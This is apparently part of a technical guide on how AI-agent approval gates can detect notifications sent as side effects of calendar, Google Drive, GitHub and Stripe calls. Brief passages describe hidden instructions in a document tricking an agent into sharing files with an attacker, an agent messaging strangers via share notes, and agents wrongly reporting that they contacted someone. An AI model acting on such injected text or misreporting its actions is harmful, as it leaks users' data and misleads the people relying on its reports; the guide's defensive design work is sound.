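A developer can settle the question by sending false for an event on a Microsoft account, with one guest whose mailbox the developer controls, then checking the response and the mailbox. The account should be an established one because Nylas warns that Microsoft may block invitations from new or trial accounts, so a spam filter, rather than the setting, might be why the inbox is empty.

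### When attendees alone decide the class

Outlook has no suppression parameter, so the consequence class of a call depends on whether the event has attendees. New events are easier to classify than in Google Calendar because the gate doesn't have to determine which notification setting applies. An event with an empty `attendees` list is an entry in the user's own calendar. If the list includes Dana, Outlook will send Dana an invitation, and the call will no longer meet Waghmare and Sufi's condition that no outside party has seen the change.

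For updates and deletions, the gate has to read the event first to find its attendees, as it does with Google.

Meeting rooms are a partial exception. Graph lists a room as an attendee of type `resource`, and the server normally checks the room's schedule and accepts or declines for it. An event whose only attendee is a room may therefore notify nobody, although some rooms require a person's approval. Because the caller sets the attendee type, a gate should instead check the address against the company's list of rooms.

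Graph can also create events in the shared calendar of a Microsoft 365 group, where other members can see an event even if it has no attendees.

The gate also needs to check each operation in a batch. For Google and Microsoft accounts, Nylas can create, change and delete up to 50 events in one request, and a single value of `notify_participants` applies to all of them. One approval could therefore cover invitations, updates and cancellations for 50 different groups of people. If some operations fail, Nylas doesn't reverse the others.

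If a gate finds that a Google Calendar call would send a notification nobody asked for, it can change the argument that controls notifications and let the call proceed. Outlook has no such argument, so the gate can only stop the call, ask the user or remove the attendees. If it removes them, it should tell the user, who may otherwise assume that Dana was invited.

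## Google Drive notices sent when a file is shared

Google Drive usually lets the caller turn off the email sent when a file is shared, whereas Outlook gives developers no way to invite people without emailing them. Sharing a file also lets someone else open it, whether or not the email is sent, and that access is often the more serious effect.

### Sharing a spreadsheet with one colleague

Suppose the user asks the agent to let Dana see the spreadsheet for Thursday's budget review. In the Drive API, a permission is a record of who may do what with a file. The wrapper shares the spreadsheet by creating one, with a call named `permissions.create`:

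```
POST /drive/v3/files/FILE_ID/permissions

{ "type": "user", "role": "reader", "emailAddress": "dana@example.com" }
```

The `type` can be a user, a group, a domain or anyone, and the `role` sets what they may do, such as read, comment or edit. Dana can now open the spreadsheet, and Google also emails Dana about it. Google's *Method* page for this call lists an optional `sendNotificationEmail` parameter, which defaults to true for users and groups. A developer used to the Calendar API, which sends no notifications for new events by default, could easily get this wrong. Google's sample for sharing with one person leaves the parameter out, so code copied from it sends the email.

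| Who gets access | `sendNotificationEmail` left out | `sendNotificationEmail=false` |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Email | No email |
| A group | Email | No email |
| Everyone in a domain | No email described | Not allowed |
| Anyone | No email described | Not allowed |
| A new owner | Email | Not allowed |

The broadest sharing settings appear to trigger the fewest notices. Google doesn't describe sending any email when the agent opens the spreadsheet to anyone with the link. A check that rated calls by how many people they email would therefore rate that call as safer than sharing the spreadsheet with only Dana.

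The `sendNotificationEmail` parameter belongs in the request's URL, not in the body with Dana's details. In *Google Drive API v3 Permissions sendNotificationEmail*, a developer put `sendNotificationEmail: false` in the body, and Google emailed the recipients anyway. Anyone who read that code or a log of the body would have concluded that no email was sent.

An error doesn't always mean that the share failed, either. Google's *Handle errors* guide includes a 400 error, normally the code for a bad request, with a message that the items "were successfully shared but emails could not be sent". But Google advises developers to tell the user that they couldn't share. If the agent mistyped Dana's address, it might correct the typo and try again without removing the wrong address's permission. After this error, the agent should list the file's permissions and delete any that the user didn't want.

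### Adding the agent's own words

`permissions.create` also accepts `emailMessage`, a plain text message that Google includes in the notification. The agent could use it to tell Dana which figures to check before Thursday. Although the call's main purpose is still to give access, the agent writes this part of the email, so a person supervising the agent should see it before it goes out. Like the setting that controls whether Google sends the notification, `emailMessage` is in the web address, so an approval screen that displays only the request body would omit both.

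Google doesn't explain what happens if a caller writes a message and also sets `sendNotificationEmail` to false. Presumably nobody receives the message. The agent might then report that it had told the recipient something when it hadn't, so a wrapper should reject the combination.

An agent with no email tool could still write to strangers by sharing a file as a pretext and putting its message in `emailMessage`. Google limits how many files an account can share in a short time but doesn't publish the number. The University of Michigan's *Google* help article on the resulting error says the limit is meant to stop accounts from spamming others with shares and ownership transfers. An agent could still send one badly judged message without reaching the limit.

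### What revoking access repairs

If the agent shared the wrong spreadsheet, it can delete Dana's permission, which ends the access that permission gave. But Dana may already have read or copied the contents, and the email stays in Dana's inbox with whatever the agent wrote in `emailMessage`.

If Dana had permission to edit, Dana may have shared the file with others, which editors can do unless the owner has switched that ability off. Each person an editor adds has a separate permission, so deleting Dana's wouldn't remove theirs.

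If `FILE_ID` identifies a folder, the same call gives Dana access to everything inside it, normally including files that people add later, because files inherit permissions from the folder that contains them. In a shared drive, which belongs to an organization, nobody can revoke that inherited access on a single file, so the agent has to change the permission on the folder or drive it came from.

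For files in a user's own Drive, the caller can limit how long a person or group has access by setting `expirationTime` on the permission, up to a year ahead. An agent sharing the spreadsheet for Thursday's meeting could set Dana's access to expire on Friday. Dana could still read it until then, but the permission wouldn't last for years if no one remembered to remove it.

### Sharing silently with an outsider

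Now suppose the user wants Pat, who works for a supplier, to have access to the same spreadsheet, but plans to send Pat the link personally:

```
POST /drive/v3/files/FILE_ID/permissions?sendNotificationEmail=false

{ "type": "user", "role": "reader", "emailAddress": "pat@supplier.example" }
```

If Pat has a Google Account, Pat can open the file as soon as the call succeeds, but may not know it is there. On the forum of Insync, a program that synchronizes Drive files, Lieu_Wilkinson reported that Insync had stopped sending notification emails, although recipients could still find the files by checking "Shared with me" in Drive (*'notify people' option in the share dialog not working*).

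People without a Google Account need the email more than account holders do. They can open shared files as "visitors" if the organization's administrator allows it. Google emails the visitor an invitation and a PIN. Once they confirm their identity with the PIN, they can use the file for seven days. To continue after that, they return to the link in the original email. Google's *Share documents with visitors* also advises visitors to open that email if they want to find the document again. Boise State University's *Visitor Sharing in Google Drive* includes choosing to notify people as a step in sharing with a non-Google address.

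A silent share with a visitor may therefore fail, or create access that the visitor can't practically use. Google's reference for `permissions.create` doesn't mention visitors, so a developer would have to test what happens. The wrapper can't tell from Pat's address whether Pat has a Google Account, because people can attach any existing email address to one. Leaving the email on is safer for an outsider unless the agent knows that they have an account.

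Administrators can also have Drive warn users before they share outside the organization. The warning helps a person using the sharing dialog, but Google doesn't specify whether a program calling the API also gets it, so a developer should build the check into the agent's own gate.

### Sharing with a group of unknown size

The third request looks almost the same as the first:

```
POST /drive/v3/files/FILE_ID/permissions

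{ "type": "group", "role": "reader", "emailAddress": "finance@example.com" }
```

When an agent shares a file with a group, the call contains only the group's address, but the group might have a few members or hundreds, and some may work for other companies. Google notifies the group by default. Google's API reference doesn't specify which members receive the notification.

Reading the file's permissions doesn't reveal how many people are in a group either. The `get_file_permissions` tool in Google's Drive MCP server returns a group's name and email address, but not its members. To count the members, a gate needs access to the company's group directory, which an agent connected only to Drive may not have. If the gate can't count them, it should treat the group as large and possibly external.

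When an agent shares a file with a group, people who join the group later can also open the file, though they did not get the email when it was sent. For example, an employee who joins Finance in March can open a spreadsheet that the agent shared with the group in December. Counting the group's members when the agent makes the call gives the audience size only for that day.

### Ownership transfers

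Google doesn't let callers turn off the notification email when they use `permissions.create` to transfer a file's ownership. It also requires them to set `transferOwnership` to true, to acknowledge that the current owner will become an editor.

Transferring ownership of a file between two personal accounts requires the new owner's consent, but a transfer between two accounts in the same organization does not. Google's *Transfer file ownership* says that for personal accounts, the current owner creates or changes a permission to mark the other person as a pending owner, and that person then accepts. If the current owner creates a new permission, Google emails the prospective owner. This email is useful because the prospective owner has to decide whether to accept. The current owner can cancel the request until the other person accepts.

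An agent may be able to avoid the compulsory notice by sharing a file silently, then making the recipient its owner in a second call. *google-drive-recursive-ownership*, the guide to an older tool for transferring whole folders, claims that Google sends no notification when the new owner already has access. Google's guide is consistent with this, since it mentions emails only when somebody creates a permission. But Google's help page tells users that they get an email when someone requests a transfer, and it makes no exception for people who already have access. A gate should check for `role=owner` in calls that change permissions as well as in calls that create them, and shouldn't rely on the email to reveal a transfer.

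### Wrappers that always send the email

Even where Google makes the email optional, an agent may not be able to turn it off. In Apps Script, Google's scripting platform, the simplest ways to share a file are the methods `addViewer` and `addEditor`, which always email the recipient, according to Agarwal's *Share Files in Google Drive without Sending Email Notifications*. Agarwal suggests calling an older version of the Drive API from the script instead and turning the email off there. The article is undated, so a developer should test both methods before relying on it. The older version's parameter is named `sendNotificationEmails`, with an extra "s" that is easy to carry over into new code by mistake.

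Until January 2026, Zapier, a service that connects apps, also gave users no way to stop the email when its Google Drive action shared a file or folder. Luca1234 (2026) complained about this in *Not possible to disable the notification email sent to recipients*, and within days Zapier added an option to turn the email off. Customers have to upgrade their existing workflows to the latest version of the Drive app to get it.

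When an agent shares a file through a tool, it can be harder to tell that Google may email the recipient. Longtran2404's *share_file*, a tool in a third-party MCP server, takes a file, an address, a role and an optional "Message to include in sharing email". It has no setting for turning the email off. An agent could reasonably leave out the message to avoid sending an email, but if the tool uses Google's default, Google would still send one without a personal note.

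### Google's MCP server has no sharing tool

Google's own Drive MCP server currently has no tool for sharing a file, so it has no default for sharing emails and no hints to assess. Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* lists 15 tools, and none of them grants access to a file. `get_file_permissions` only reads permissions, and `request_access` only asks for access.

Google may add a sharing tool to the server. *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (May 2026) listed "permissions management" among the server's features, and the setup guide still gives sharing files as an example of an action that needs a user's approval. If Google doesn't add the tool before it requires agents to use its own servers, agents that now call `permissions.create` directly may have no permitted way to share files.

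An agent can still give people access through the existing tools. `create_file` accepts a parent folder's ID, and the new file inherits that folder's permissions. If the agent saves its notes on a supplier's prices in a folder that Pat can open, Pat can read them, even though the call includes no recipient and has no notification setting. Google labels `create_file` as open-world and not destructive. The open-world label is more accurate than the closed-world label on `create_event`, but these labels don't show who can open the folder. The client should check the folder's permissions before it lets the agent save anything confidential there.

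### For and against silent sharing

The main reason to turn off the email is to avoid sending people too many messages. Luca1234 wanted to give groups and collaborators access without unwanted emails, and to send the links separately. An agent that sets up a new project might share 50 files in a minute, and 50 notices would help nobody. People who get that many may also stop reading them and miss an important one.

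However, people often discover a mistake through the email. If the agent picks the wrong Dana from the user's contacts, that Dana may reply that the spreadsheet must be for someone else. Without the email, Dana and the user might never learn of the error, and the permission would stay in place. Recipients may also not want the access. For example, a consultant who works for two competitors may not want access to one company's pricing file, but can't ask the company to remove it without knowing about it.

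The notice is an imperfect way to catch a mistaken share, because it goes to the person who shouldn't have access and invites them to open the file. If the agent shares a file with the wrong person without a notice and realizes the mistake an hour later, it may be able to revoke the permission before that person sees the file. The notice also does little against theft, because if hidden instructions in a document trick the agent into sharing a file with an attacker, the attacker is the one notified.

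It would be better to alert the user. The wrapper could suppress the 50 emails to the project team, send the user one list of the files and people involved, and set the permissions to expire. This spares the team the emails and still shows the new permissions to the person most likely to spot a wrong name. The list doesn't help the consultant, so the wrapper should normally leave the email on for outsiders.

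Suppressing the notice can make a call less serious only by removing the effects of the email. It must not lower the class of the grant, because Pat can read the spreadsheet either way. Glama's *Hardened Google Workspace MCP* describes a server whose developer removed file sharing altogether because an attacker could use it to get data out of the account. Sharing files without a notice would have left that risk in place.

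Waghmare and Sufi's condition about outside parties could lead a gate to misclassify a silent share, because Pat may not have seen anything immediately after the share. Pat could open the file a minute later, with no further call from the agent for the gate to check. The gate therefore has to classify the grant by what it allows Pat to do and, whether or not Drive sends the email, ask the user before sharing the spreadsheet. If the email is off, the approval prompt should also state that Pat won't get a message, since the user may then be the only person who can notice a mistake.

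## GitHub mentions, where the text itself triggers the notification

An agent can notify someone on GitHub just by mentioning them in the text of a comment. No parameter turns this notification on or off, so the only way to find out whom the call mentions is to read the text. When an agent shares a Drive file with a named person, by contrast, the person's address has its own field.

### One comment about a broken import

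Suppose the user keeps the script that imports the budget figures in a GitHub repository, which stores a project's code and its history. Somebody has opened an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks, because the March figures appear twice. The user asks the agent to add what it has found, and the agent calls `add_issue_comment`, a tool on GitHub's official MCP server:

```json
{
  "owner": "example-user",
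  "repo": "budget-tools",
  "issue_number": 42,
  "body": "The March sheet is read twice. @dana-example wrote the importer."
}
```

When an agent posts a GitHub comment that includes someone's username after an @ sign, GitHub notifies that person. Editing an existing comment to mention someone also notifies them, according to GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax*. Mentions work the same way in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others review, and in discussions, which are forum threads attached to a repository.

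The tool requires these four arguments and accepts no others. A gate that checks for a recipient field won't find one, and a log that records only argument names will be the same whether the comment notifies nobody or fifty people.

Dana's settings determine whether the notice arrives in an inbox on GitHub's website, in the mobile app, by email, or in several of these places. GitHub keeps a notice in the website's inbox for five months, or longer if Dana saves it. If the agent deletes the comment a minute later, any email it triggered stays in Dana's mailbox.

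The mention also subscribes Dana to the issue, so later comments trigger more notifications until Dana unsubscribes, and a new mention restarts them. An agent that mentions the same people in every weekly status update would therefore keep restarting notifications for those who had unsubscribed.

Whether Dana's notice counts as built-in depends on why the agent wrote the @ sign, although the call is identical either way. If the user asked the agent to get Dana's attention, the agent is deliberately sending a message, and a supervisor can read it beforehand. If the agent only meant to credit Dana for the importer, the alert is a side effect of the @ sign. To name someone without alerting them, an agent can leave out the @ sign and write "Dana wrote the importer".

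### Code that looks like a username

Programming languages also use the @ sign. In Python, `@classmethod` is a standard label that programmers put above a function to change how it works. Suppose the agent finds that this label is missing and posts the corrected code as ordinary text:

```json
{
  "owner": "example-user",
  "repo": "budget-tools",
  "issue_number": 42,
  "body": "The function should start like this:\n\n@classmethod\ndef from_sheet(cls, path):"
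}
```

GitHub treats `@classmethod` in this comment as a mention of whoever has that username. That person has nothing to do with the budget script, but GitHub may notify them and subscribe them to the issue. Neither the user nor the agent meant to contact anyone, and a supervisor who reads the text before approving it will probably see only code.

The agent can avoid this by putting code in backticks, with one on each side of a short piece or three on the lines before and after a longer block. GitHub doesn't apply its usual formatting to text inside backticks. Models usually format code this way, but an agent that copies an error log or part of a file into a comment may not. A wrapper could put pasted files and logs in a code block automatically.

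According to GitHub, a mention notifies a person only if they can read the repository and, if an organization owns it, are a member of that organization. By this rule, the stranger called `classmethod` would be notified of the comment if `budget-tools` were a public repository on the user's personal account, but not if it were private or belonged to the user's company.

The same rule applies when an agent copies old issues into a new repository, because it writes every mention again, and a project's history may contain thousands. If the new repository is private and only the user can read it, the copies shouldn't notify anyone. In a public repository on a personal account, the import could notify everyone mentioned in the old issues, including people who left the project years ago.

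A program can find strings that look like mentions fairly easily, but it needs more information to work out who will be notified. It has to ignore text inside code blocks and check whether each account exists and can read the repository. It can also mistake package names for team mentions, which have the form `@organization/team-name`, because many JavaScript packages have names of the same form, such as `@babel/core`.

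### Teams, assignees, reviewers and watchers

A single team mention can reach many people. GitHub notifies the members of the team and of any child teams (smaller teams within it), and subscribes the team's members to the conversation. If the agent mentions a team of 40 and the issue then gets ten more comments, those comments could produce 400 more notifications, assuming nobody unsubscribes. Counting @ signs is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people the text will notify.

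Other calls name people in separate fields. `issue_write`, the MCP tool for creating and changing issues, has a list of `assignees`, the people responsible for the work. The tool for opening a pull request has a list of `reviewers`, which can include teams. GitHub notifies the people in these lists, and a gate can read the names from the arguments.

Some recipients appear in neither the text nor the arguments. A repository can designate owners for particular files. GitHub's *Types of notifications*, a help page for an older version of the software that companies run on their own servers, lists these owners among the people notified when somebody opens a pull request that changes their files. Adding a commit (a saved set of code changes) to an open pull request also notifies its subscribers. An agent that fixes a typo in a file can therefore alert somebody without writing a comment.

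| What the agent does | Whom GitHub notifies | Where a gate can find them |
|---|---|---|
| Writes `@username` | That person, if they have access | In the text |
| Writes `@organization/team-name` | The team and its child teams | Team name in the text, members in GitHub |
| Assigns an issue | The assignee | In `assignees` |
| Requests a review | The reviewer or team | In `reviewers` |
| Opens a pull request that changes an owned file | The file's owner | In the repository's `CODEOWNERS` file |
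| Adds a comment | Everyone subscribed to the thread | In GitHub's stored subscriptions |
| Opens an issue | People watching the repository | In GitHub's stored subscriptions |

The last row matters most in a company. People can watch a repository to subscribe to all its activity, and by default GitHub subscribes them to the repositories and teams they join. A developer who joined the project two years ago and never changed this setting may get a notification about every new issue, including those an agent opens without @mentioning anyone.

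A gate can estimate this audience from `subscribers_count` in the repository's record. Despite its name, `watchers_count` is the number of people who have starred the repository, and a star is a bookmark. In GitHub's sample data, `subscribers_count` is 42, while `watchers_count` is 80, the same as the number of stars. `subscribers_count` still doesn't give the number of people who will get a particular notice, because people can choose to follow only some kinds of activity, such as releases.

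Assignments can also fail without an error. If the agent's account doesn't have push access, which is permission to change the code, GitHub creates the issue but drops the assignees. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues* documents this. The API's full response lists the actual assignees, so a program could detect that Dana is missing, but the MCP server shortens that response to an ID and a web address. The agent may then report that it has assigned the issue to Dana, even though Dana wasn't notified.

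An agent that updates an issue can unassign people by accident, because the list of assignees it sends replaces the existing list. If Dana is already assigned and the agent sends only Pat's name, GitHub assigns Pat and removes Dana. The MCP tool describes the field only as "Usernames to assign to this issue", so an agent could easily assume that sending Pat's name keeps Dana assigned. GitHub's reference doesn't specify whether Dana gets a notification about the removal.

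### A warning that doesn't reach the agent

GitHub discloses that creating an issue notifies people. Its entry for that request contains the same sentence as its entry for comments: "This endpoint triggers notifications." An endpoint is the address to which a program sends a particular kind of request. The sentence is accurate and clear, but GitHub doesn't explain there who gets notified or how to prevent it. The request's parameters set the issue's title, text, labels, assignees and similar details, and none of them controls notifications.

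The next sentence in the same entry warns that creating content too quickly may lead to rate limiting, where GitHub temporarily refuses further requests. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* also lists creating too much content in a short time as a reason for a limit. GitHub may have put the warnings about notifications and rate limiting together because creating many issues also sends many notifications. However, limiting the number of issues doesn't limit how many people each one notifies. One issue that mentions a large team could notify more people than 30 issues in a repository that nobody watches.

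The reference entry for updating an issue doesn't warn about notifications, even though an update can add an assignee and an edit to a comment can add a mention. A developer who labeled requests by searching the reference for "notifications" would mark creation as notifying people and updates as silent.

A program that sets a custom field on a GitHub issue, such as its priority, can give a reason and a confidence level. It can also set `suggest` to true, and GitHub then stores the change as a suggestion for a person to review. These options would suit an agent, but they apply only to fields, so an agent that writes a comment mentioning 40 people can't submit it for review in the same way.

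The tool descriptions in GitHub's official MCP server don't repeat the warning. The description of `issue_write` is "Create a new or update an existing issue in a GitHub repository", and the longer description of `add_issue_comment` explains when to use it for pull requests. In GitHub's code from February 2026, neither description mentions notifications, and the tool list published with version 1.4.0 in June doesn't mention them for these tools either. An agent that knows about mentions must have learned about them in training or from its developer's instructions.

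The server has several notification tools, including `manage_notification_subscription` and `mark_all_notifications_read`, but they manage only the notifications that the user receives, not those that the agent's comments trigger for other people.

GitHub's hints are less misleading than Google's. In the February code, GitHub marks both writing tools as not read-only and omits the other three hints, so MCP's cautious defaults apply. A client that follows the standard will therefore treat a comment more carefully than Google's `create_event`, but the hints still don't indicate that the comment will notify Dana.

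`issue_write` also covers both creating and updating an issue, which GitHub documents differently. GitHub (2025) combined the separate tools for these requests in October of that year, and the agent now chooses between them with the `method` argument. A client that stores a user's approval by tool name could let the agent open new issues when the user had only approved correcting a title, and each new issue notifies the repository's watchers.

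The February code included an experimental mode that let the user read a new issue's text before GitHub notified anyone else. In this mode, if the client could display a form, `issue_write` opened one and told the model that the issue didn't exist yet and that the user had to click Submit. `add_issue_comment` had no such step and passed the comment to GitHub's API unchanged.

A company that runs its own copy of the server could add the missing warning to the tool's description. The code looks up each description under a key and uses GitHub's wording only if it finds no other. Adding a sentence such as "Posting notifies subscribers and anyone you mention with @" would give the agent the warning that developers get from the REST reference.

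### Why commit messages stopped notifying people

Until 8 December 2025, mentions also triggered notifications in commit messages, the short descriptions that programmers write for each set of changes. An agent that saved a change with the message "Fixes double import reported by @dana-example" would notify Dana once the commit reached GitHub. GitHub said in *Removing notifications for @mentions in commit messages* (2025) that it ended these notifications to reduce unwanted noise. Mentions in issues, pull requests and discussions still trigger them.

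Commit messages caused particular trouble because a fork, a personal copy of a repository, includes old commits with their messages. In *How can I ignore email notifications on commits mentioning my GitHub handle*, from April 2021, Stinner told other maintainers of the Python language about a growing number of emails from forks. An automated tool had been adding the line "Automerge-Triggered-By: @vstinner" to commits in the main project, and GitHub emailed Stinner again when those commits arrived in somebody's fork.

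Stinner could unsubscribe from one fork at a time, but people kept making new ones, and GitHub's settings had no option to turn off only this kind of mention. Another maintainer replied that the tool now wrote "GH:vstinner", without the @ sign. That helped with new commits, but the old ones were already in thousands of copies, and nobody could edit the messages in all of them.

Guido van Rossum, who created Python, traced the latest burst of emails to a colleague who had updated a fork that was thousands of commits behind. Van Rossum suspected that GitHub had treated the old commits as new. Updating a fork is routine, and the colleague had no reason to expect that it would email anyone. An agent that maintains forks for its user could have run the same kind of update every night.

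Later in the thread, Stinner found a recent post by a GitHub employee saying the problem should be fixed. Paul Ganssle, another participant, had asked for more than a fix, including a setting to stop all notifications about mentions in commit messages. More than four years later, GitHub turned these notifications off for everyone. Its announcement doesn't mention forks, so the Python maintainers' complaint is an example of the unwanted notifications but may not have led to the decision.

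The change also shows how a risk label can become wrong while the call stays the same. Suppose a company decided in November 2025 that its agent must ask before saving a commit whose message contains an @ sign. A month later, the rule was interrupting users to prevent a notice that GitHub no longer sent. A program that reviewed labels whenever a tool's definition changed would not have caught this, because the agent's tools, their arguments and their descriptions were all the same as before.

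Requesting an older version of the API wouldn't have preserved the old behavior. GitHub releases dated versions of its REST API, and a program can request a particular one so that its code keeps working. But the announcement set one date for all users and made no exception for older versions.

This error is mild, because the outdated label only makes the agent ask too often. The opposite error would be worse, because if GitHub brought these notices back, a company that had labeled commit messages as silent would let its agent notify people without asking. A label should therefore at least record its date and the documentation it is based on.

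Under the new rule, an agent can still notify someone by accident when it reuses a commit message. Developers often use the same words for a commit message and its pull request description, as several of the messages Stinner quoted show. The mention of Dana no longer triggers a notification in the commit message, but it does if the agent copies it into the pull request. The wrapper therefore has to check the text again each time the agent posts it somewhere else.

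### How GitHub Agentic Workflows filters mentions

GitHub has built a control for this problem into GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents as automated jobs in a repository. The agent in such a job can't post anything itself. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, describes how a comment gets from the agent to the issue:

1. The agent, which has permission only to read, calls a tool such as `add_comment`.
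2. An MCP server next to the agent checks the format of the request and writes it to a file.
3. GitHub's storage passes the file to a separate job.
4. That job, which has permission to write, filters the text, applies the limits and posts the comment.

The tool replies to the agent with an ID for the request. According to *Safe Outputs*, GitHub's reference for people who configure these workflows, this ID confirms only that the system has recorded the request, not that it has posted anything. The delay between recording and posting makes it possible to filter the full text before anyone is notified.

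By default, the posting job puts backticks around mentions so that GitHub treats them as code. It makes exceptions for verified collaborators on the repository and for people connected with the event that started the workflow, such as the issue's author or assignees. In the earlier example, the stranger called `classmethod` would get no notification even if the agent had forgotten the backticks, while Dana would get one if Dana is a collaborator.

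The person who sets up the workflow can adjust the filter:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed-collaborators` | On | Lets the agent mention the repository's collaborators |
| `allow-context` | On | Lets it mention people involved in the event |
| `allowed` | Set by the workflow's author | People and bots that the agent may always mention |
| `allowed-teams` | Set by the workflow's author | Teams whose members the agent may mention |
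| `max` | 50 | Mentions per message |
| `max-bot-mentions` | 10 | Mentions of bots that can start other automations |

Setting `mentions: false` blocks all mentions. For `allowed-teams`, the job looks up the team's current members each time it runs, so nobody has to edit a list when someone joins. The setting covers individual members but not bot accounts. GitHub's description doesn't make clear whether the agent may also mention the team by name, which would notify every member.

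The posting job does the lookups, and GitHub's specification forbids the agent's job from doing them. Reading a team's membership may require a credential that the agent otherwise doesn't need. If hidden instructions in an issue took control of the agent, it would have no such credential to leak and couldn't change the result of the lookup.

Bots get a separate limit because a mention can do more than notify them. Writing `@copilot`, for example, can start another AI agent, which may then post its own comments. By default, the filter leaves the first ten bot mentions in a message unchanged and blocks only the rest, although one is enough to start an unwanted job. A workflow that never needs to call another bot should set this limit to zero.

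The limit of 50 mentions is also high for a comment by an unattended agent. By default, a workflow can post only one comment per run, but one that runs every hour could still make 1,200 mentions a day without exceeding either limit. Most projects could set `max` to three or four without noticing a difference.

The system also affects other people through assignments and review requests, which have their own settings and default limits of one assignment and three reviewers. People who are already subscribed to the issue or who watch the repository get their usual notices about the comment whether or not it mentions anyone, so the mention filter doesn't affect them.

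The system can also create issues that the workflow's author didn't ask for. If the author configures no outputs, GitHub still lets the agent create one issue per run. By default, the system also reports failed runs as issues. A new issue can notify everyone who watches the repository, so an agent that fails overnight because of a temporary server error might alert a whole department. The author can turn off the failure reports, limit them to certain kinds of failure or send them to another repository.

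References to other issues can have a similar effect. If the agent writes `owner/repo#456`, GitHub adds an entry to the history of issue 456, which may belong to another project. The system allows all such references by default, but the author can restrict them to chosen repositories. GitHub describes the entry as clutter and doesn't say whether it notifies anyone. Even without a notification, people who read the issue can see that the user's project referred to it.

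The author can preview all this in "staged" mode, which shows what the system would have posted without posting it. This is a good way to test a new workflow, because a test comment in a real repository sends real notifications.

The filter is part of Agentic Workflows, not GitHub's API, so a developer who connects an agent to the ordinary MCP server has to build a similar check into the wrapper. GitHub's design is a good model, especially because it separates the agent that writes the text from the program that checks who may receive it.

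### When the filter stops a necessary mention

Filtering mentions may prevent the agent from reaching someone whose help it needs. Suppose Pat, who works for the supplier, designed the spreadsheet that the script can't read. The repository is public and on the user's own account, and Pat isn't a collaborator and has never taken part in the issue. The agent works out that only Pat can explain the format and writes "@pat-example, which column holds the invoice date?" The filter puts backticks around Pat's name, so GitHub posts the comment without notifying Pat.

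The user may not notice for some time that Pat wasn't notified, because the comment still shows Pat's name, in the typeface GitHub uses for code, and most readers would assume Pat had been told. The agent can't correct the mistake because it doesn't take part in the posting job. It may even end its report by claiming that it asked Pat.

The filter does the most harm when the agent needs to bring in somebody new. If Pat had already commented on the issue, Pat would normally be subscribed and would get a notice about the new comment despite the backticks. If the repository belonged to an organization that Pat wasn't a member of, the mention wouldn't have notified Pat even without the filter, because of GitHub's own rule.

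A configuration error can also make it block the wrong people. When a workflow posts to a different repository, the job checks that repository's collaborators. If its credential can't read that list, the job doesn't fall back on the list from the workflow's own repository, so a colleague who works on both projects could miss a notification. This is the safer way to fail, but the workflow's author should test it with a real colleague's name before relying on it.

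For ordinary work, the default is still better. If the filter stops a useful mention, the user loses only a day, because they can contact Pat the next day. But nobody can take back notifications that an agent sends to 50 strangers, who may blame the user because the notifications came from the user's project.

A security flaw or a failed payment run is different, because a day's delay could do real damage. The workflow's author should decide in advance who must hear about such problems and add those people to `allowed` or their team to `allowed-teams`. It would also help if the posting job listed the filtered names for the user, who could then contact Pat directly or decide that the agent's question wasn't worth Pat's time.

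Allowlists also become outdated, because a person who leaves the project stays on the `allowed` list until somebody removes them. Team lists don't have this problem if the organization keeps its teams current, so they are usually the better choice for anything urgent. But Pat belongs to no team at the user's company, so the author would have to add Pat by name.

A wrapper for the ordinary MCP server could handle Pat's case better by asking the user before it posts the comment. It could show the text, the people mentioned and the number of people who watch the repository. The user knows whether Pat expects questions and can approve that one mention. Agentic Workflows often run when nobody is there to answer, so the people who write them have to decide which mentions to allow before they know what the agent will write.

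## Payment receipts and invoices emailed to customers

A gate may have to check the business's account settings to determine whether a payment will trigger an email, whereas it can find a GitHub mention by reading the comment. The email rarely changes how strictly the gate should treat a payment, because charging someone is already serious. It matters more for the few calls that email a customer without moving money.

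### One charge and one refund

Suppose the user's company sells training courses, and the user asks the agent to charge Kim, a returning customer, $200 for a place. The wrapper sends Stripe this request:

```
POST /v1/payment_intents

amount=20000
currency=usd
customer=cus_kim
payment_method=pm_kim_card
payment_method_types[]=card
confirm=true
```

When the payment succeeds, Stripe creates a receipt with its own web address, whether or not it emails anyone. It emails the receipt to the address in Kim's record if the "Successful payments" switch is on in the business's Stripe dashboard and the business's public details include the required contact information.

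Two days later Kim drops out, and the user asks for a refund. The agent needs only the payment's ID:

```
POST /v1/refunds

payment_intent=pi_kim_course
```

A separate setting controls refund emails, so Kim could get an email about the charge but none about the refund. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a card refund takes about 5 to 10 business days to appear, and if the business issues it soon after the charge, the charge may disappear from the statement instead. Without a refund email, Kim might wait for a credit that never appears.

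Stripe's documentation is inconsistent about whether guests (customers who paid without a stored customer record) get refund emails. The refund guide lists a customer record with an email address as a condition for the email, but the receipts guide says no such record is necessary and specifies the language of refund emails to guests. A gate should treat a guest refund as one that may send an email.

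Some refunds require an email to the customer. If Kim had paid by bank transfer, Stripe might not know which account to refund. It would then email Kim to ask, and Kim would have 45 days to answer. Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* describes no way to turn this email off, although `instructions_email` changes where it goes. An agent should never guess that address, because the email links to the page that collects the bank details, and a stranger who received it might enter their own.

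| Event | Email to Kim | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment succeeds | Receipt | "Successful payments" switch, or an address in the call |
| Agent refunds the card payment | Refund receipt | "Refunds" switch |
| Stripe lacks bank details for a refund | Request for the details | No switch described |
| Bank can't complete the transfer | Second request | No switch described |

When a refund is waiting for bank details, Stripe records when it sent the email and to which address in a field called `email_sent`. A wrapper can pass this on to the agent. Google's calendar tools don't provide such evidence for invitations.

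### When the call and the account setting disagree

The agent could also have put an address in the charge request itself, in an optional field called `receipt_email`. In live mode, where payments use real money, the field and the switch combine as follows:

| `receipt_email` | "Successful payments" on | "Successful payments" off |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an address | Email to that address | Email to that address |
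| Left out | Email to the address in the customer's record | No email |

If the field contains an address, a receipt goes there regardless of the company's setting. No value in the field turns receipts off, so if the company has switched them on, the agent can't stop Kim's receipt by leaving the field out. The agent could redirect the receipt by entering the user's own address, but Kim would then miss the message most likely to reveal a wrong amount.

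Stripe has worked this way since June 2014, when Sexton (2014) announced the new field in *Charge API Action does not allow Email and no Purchase Email*, a thread for Stripe developers. Sexton warned in the announcement that the field would ignore the business's email settings.

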